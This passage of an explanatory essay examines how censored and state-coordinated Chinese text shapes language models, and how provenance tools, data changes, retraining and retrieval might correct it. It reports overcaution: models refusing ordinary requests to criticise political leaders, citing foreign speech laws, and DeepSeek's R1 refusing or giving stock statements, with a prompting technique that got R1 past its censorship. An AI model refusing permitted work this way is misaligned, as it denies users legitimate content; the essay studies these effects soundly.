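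Most of these matches are common phrases, so the tool keeps the least probable ones. It scores each phrase by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. A phrase of four tokens that each make up 1% of the data scores one in a hundred million, while a phrase of two tokens that each occur once in a million scores one in a trillion, so the tool would keep the shorter phrase first. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the developers' test, it keeps 23 phrases. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them by relevance to the whole conversation.

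This could help an auditor who suspects that a sentence about the National People's Congress came from a party newspaper, but it works only for exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code after renaming some variables. Every new name broke up the match, and for passages of more than 15 tokens the tool was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first. An English answer based on a Chinese article would be even harder to trace, since the two share almost no wording.

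A match does not prove influence either, because the model might have written the same sentence without the matching documents. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents the tool retrieves as causes of the answer. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a less careful claim from Ai2, that with the tool "you can see not only what the model is doing, but why".

Influence functions come closer to measuring causes, because they estimate how much a particular training document affected a particular answer. In 2025, Liu, Blanton and colleagues considered them too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) describes a later study that used them to investigate where a model learned to interpret people's beliefs and intentions. The researchers added up the estimates across documents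 to see which kinds of text mattered. A similar study could estimate how much state media contributes to answers about Chinese politics.

Neither method can find a deleted article. OLMoTrace searches the training data for words in the model's answer, and an answer that omits a shooting contains no words about it. Influence functions score only documents that are in the corpus. To look for missing text, an auditor has to search the training data for facts from the checklist. If many Chinese documents mention a protest but almost none mention the arrests, while documents about comparable events elsewhere usually do, the gap probably comes from the training data itself.

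The auditor could also search the corpus for sentences from the archive of deleted articles. A match on the original website would mean that a crawler saved the page before the censors removed it, while a match on the archive's site would mean that the text reached the corpus through the archive. This search requires an open corpus with plenty of Chinese text. The multilingual Swiss model described in *Apertus* (2025) may be a good place to start, because that paper lists related work on the FineWeb2 corpus, on indexing training data and on attributing a model's output to its training data.

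### Changing the training data

Ahmed and colleagues recommend that developers clean censored content out of their training data, but they did not test this. Cleaning would be easiest before training. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove a specific influence from a finished model without making the model worse.

Blocking known government and news websites would miss most of the state-coordinated text, so developers would have to compare every Chinese document with a collection of state articles, as Waight and colleagues did. This method would also discard some legitimate pages, including those that quote an official statement to criticise it. Using a classifier trained on censored text is even riskier, because Ahmed and colleagues' classifier labelled 13% of the *New York Times*'s Chinese articles as censored.

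A developer can down-weight official text, using it less often in training, instead of deleting it. In CulturaX, up to 24% of the documents that mention certain leaders or institutions match state-coordinated media. If a developer included only a quarter of those matching documents, their share would fall from 24% (24 of every 100) to about 7% (6 of every 82). The Llama 2 experiment suggests that this should make answers less favourable to Beijing, but it probably would not restore missing facts. It might even remove some, because state media are often the fullest source on appointments, laws and official statistics.

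Labelling keeps the text and tells the model where it came from. Before training, the developer adds a line to each document naming, for example, the news agency and the government that owns it. The model could then learn that certain phrases usually come from official sources, and perhaps attribute them in its answers. This addresses Waight and colleagues' complaint that models separate information from its source. But *Believe It or Not* found that models absorbed false claims despite clear warnings, so labels alone may have little effect on a model's beliefs. Labels based on web addresses would also miss official wording on other sites.

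Adding text is the only one of these changes that could supply missing facts. Newspapers in Taiwan, diaspora websites and archives of deleted articles contain material that mainland sites lack. Adding Chinese text should be much more effective than adding English reporting, because little knowledge passed between languages in the experiments by Gaber and colleagues. Commercial models probably transfer more knowledge between languages, but one article in Chinese should still do as much as several in English.

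The main problem is quantity. A couple of thousand archived articles are very little text next to CulturaX's 189 million Chinese documents, and a model may not learn a fact that appears only once in its training data. Developers could repeat the articles, reword the same facts or translate foreign reports into Chinese. They might not have to restart pretraining, since the documents that Tice and colleagues added had most of their effect even when used only late in pretraining.

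Archives have gaps too, because someone has to save an article before it disappears, which is more likely for a famous writer's essay than for a worker's post about unpaid wages. Exile media and Taiwanese newspapers also have political leanings, and adding a lot of their text could replace one slant with another. Developers would also need permission from publishers, and should consider whether reproducing a deleted post could endanger its author.

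### Retraining the model

Changes after pretraining cost less, and a developer can target them at particular subjects. One option is to use more instructions and example answers in Chinese, since translating the post-training data into Chinese reduced the effect of scripted news in the Llama 2 experiment. But the examples would need to cover politics, because post-training on other subjects may not remove a slant.

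Ahmed and colleagues also recommend multilingual alignment, by which they mean keeping a model's abilities similar across languages. A developer could ask a model the same question in several languages and reward it when the answers contain the same facts. But consistent answers can still be inaccurate or incomplete. If a model gives 60 facts in English and 30 of the same facts in Chinese, training could make the answers consistent by raising the Chinese figure to 60 or by lowering the English one to 30. The reward should therefore depend on checked facts, not on agreement alone.

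Treating the English answer as correct is also a mistake, because commercial models answer some questions about local facts more accurately in the local language. Training a model to give consistent answers across languages could also hide a slant from audits that compare languages, because a model whose answers favored Beijing equally in every language would pass.

In the best-known attempt to retrain a censored model, the American company Perplexity AI turned DeepSeek's R1 into R1 1776. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model with 40,000 multilingual prompts about them. Although R1's censorship came mainly from its developer rather than the web, the project shows the strengths and limits of targeted retraining.

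Naseh and colleagues tested R1 1776 on the 10,030 English questions that the original R1 had censored. The retrained model refused none of them and never gave a standard pro-China statement, so the retraining was a complete success if judged only by refusals.

They then compared the accuracy of R1 1776 and the original R1 on 600 of the questions, using a prompting technique that made the original R1 answer instead of giving its usual statement. Two OpenAI models judged which answer was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58% of cases, and o3 chose it in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08. The original R1 correctly traced his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the 1970s and described him as a signatory of the charter. The original model therefore contained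 the correct facts, and retraining may have made them harder to retrieve or made the new model more likely to invent dramatic details.

This result needs some caution because Naseh and colleagues were comparing Perplexity's model with their own technique, the judges were models that could be wrong about obscure dissidents, and a preference does not show how many errors either answer contained. They also report that the original R1's answers were closer to those of o3-mini-high in 70% of cases. This shows only a resemblance to one American model, though they treat it as a sign of less bias.

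Companies often quantize a model, storing its parameters less precisely so that it costs less to run. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that quantization significantly changed the behaviour of Perplexity's retrained model, and concluded that this undermines claims that its censorship was removed. An audit of the full model may therefore not apply to the quantized version that people use.

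Retraining a model the size of R1, which has about 671 billion parameters, is expensive too. Naseh and colleagues consider it beyond the means of academic researchers. Outside groups can write the checklists and test the results, but they will usually depend on companies to correct the model.

### Changing how people use the model

The simplest remedy users can try themselves is to ask in English and tell the model to reply in Chinese, so that it might draw more on what it learned from English text. Ahmed and colleagues tried this on their seven models and concluded that it reduced the difference between Simplified and Traditional Chinese answers in most of them, but did not remove it.

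English prompts improved some measures but not others. The models refused 17,685 times when asked in Chinese and 8,741 times when asked in English. With English prompts, the number of models that associated the subjects with fewer opinionated adjectives in Simplified fell from three to none. The number whose Simplified answers were closer to Baidu Baike fell only from four to three, and most of those three were not among the original four. The number with a significant difference in neutral tone rose from four to six. English prompts therefore seem to help more with refusals than with hedging.

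Asking in English has other drawbacks. People who do not know English cannot do it unless the chatbot translates their questions automatically. Translation can also lose a name or an allusion, and Diskind and colleagues found that English is not always the best language for finding a fact.

Ahmed and colleagues also advise users to choose smaller models, because they seemed less affected than larger ones from the same company. Their results support this only weakly. Of the eight results for each model, the researchers counted six as evidence of bias for GPT-4o and five for GPT-4o Mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had five and the smaller Haiku four, but the smaller Gemini model had five and the larger one four. Smaller models also tend to store fewer facts, so switching to one could reduce a slight slant but add errors.

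Retrieval is more promising for missing facts. The system searches a collection of documents, adds relevant passages to the prompt and tells the model to base its answer on them. The tests by Goldman and colleagues and by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models use such passages well, even when they are in another language or contain facts the model never learned.

Retrieval may also get around some deliberate restrictions. Naseh and colleagues translated the 1,965 deleted articles into English, then asked R1 to summarise them or translate them into another language. They saw no censorship in either task, although R1 censored direct questions about the same subjects. Answering a question from a retrieved passage is somewhere between processing a supplied text and answering a direct question, so it would need its own test.

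The result depends on the sources. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, warns that state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media and adapt their articles to rank highly in searches (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*). A chatbot that searches the open web could therefore bring in more propaganda than it learned in training. Choosing the sources in advance reduces this risk, but someone has to maintain the list and pay for articles behind paywalls. A search in Chinese should also include Traditional Chinese and English sources, or the results may have the same gaps as the training data.

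### What developers report

Developers are best placed to test these corrections because they can change the training data and measure the effect. Osmonbekov (2026), reporting for Fortune in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, asked four developers about the research. Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

Osmonbekov notes that Anthropic has reported a score of 94% for Claude on the company's own test of political even-handedness. An overall score cannot show whether a model treats a subject the same way in Chinese as in English. A model could treat two American parties equally and still describe the Politburo more favourably in Chinese. To address this, a company would have to publish results for each language and for governments other than its own.

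Osmonbekov also describes tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its content decisions. The board gave ten commercial models the same political requests about leaders of five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, and five freer countries. The models refused to write criticism of leaders in 34% of cases for the restrictive countries and 14% for the freer ones, even though the testers were in Australia.

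Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Google's Gemini 3 Pro seem to have learned about some countries' speech restrictions and applied them to people those restrictions do not cover. In one refusal to write a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Gemini 3 Pro cited laws against insulting the monarch when it refused similar requests about Thailand and Cambodia. A shortage of critical text is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the refusals. Removing state media from the training data would not correct the problem, since a model could learn the same thing from an accurate foreign report about a country's speech laws. But Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can evidently avoid it.

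### Whether any training data can be neutral

Critics can object that a developer who removes Chinese state media but keeps Western newspapers is only replacing Beijing's politics with its own. The flyingpenguin blog post *State media control influences LLMs just look at George Washington* makes a version of this argument, contending that the criterion Waight and colleagues apply to Chinese propaganda also fits American accounts of George Washington, which textbooks, monuments, government historians and leading newspapers repeat in much the same form.

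The comparison is fair with regard to repetition, since a model can learn a national myth from any text that appears often enough, whether or not a government ordered it. But the same post says that documents contradicting the myth have been public all along. American historians can publish them, so crawlers can copy them for models to learn from. When Chinese censors promote the official account and also delete the evidence against it, a model has much less contradicting text to learn from.

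A consistent rule would therefore depend on how a text was produced, not on which side it takes. A developer could label or down-weight articles that any government, including a friendly one, orders newspapers to print, and publish the rule so that others could check it. This would not satisfy everyone, because governments also influence the press through advertising, access and ownership, and someone has to decide which kinds of influence the rule covers.

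Leaving the data alone is not neutral either, because the mix of text in a crawl already reflects what censors deleted, what governments paid to publish and which newspapers put their articles behind a paywall. Developers also filter and reweight their data for other reasons. FineWeb2, for example, repeats some documents more than others.

In 2021, Yang and Roberts doubted that existing methods for reducing racial and gender bias in word embeddings could be applied to attitudes towards democracy or surveillance, because nobody could say what an unbiased attitude would be. The only standard they could propose was a corpus from which no idea is automatically excluded.

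This standard is a reason to add what censors took out, and a reason not to remove all state media, since that would exclude the Chinese government's own arguments. It doesn't specify how much weight each view should have, so a corpus could meet it with a single critical article among a million favourable ones. Developers would still have to make a political judgement about proportions.

They can avoid some of that judgement by correcting facts before tone. People who disagree about whether the Communist Party has governed well can still agree that police arrested a particular lawyer on a particular day. The choice of facts can be slanted too, so an audit should include facts that embarrass other governments and facts that reflect well on China's. Researchers with different political views could also help write the checklist.

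Yang and Roberts also warned that it is hard to work out afterwards which views a corpus lacks. Archives of deleted articles make this easier, but they don't include articles that people in China decided not to write, and a developer cannot add those to a corpus.
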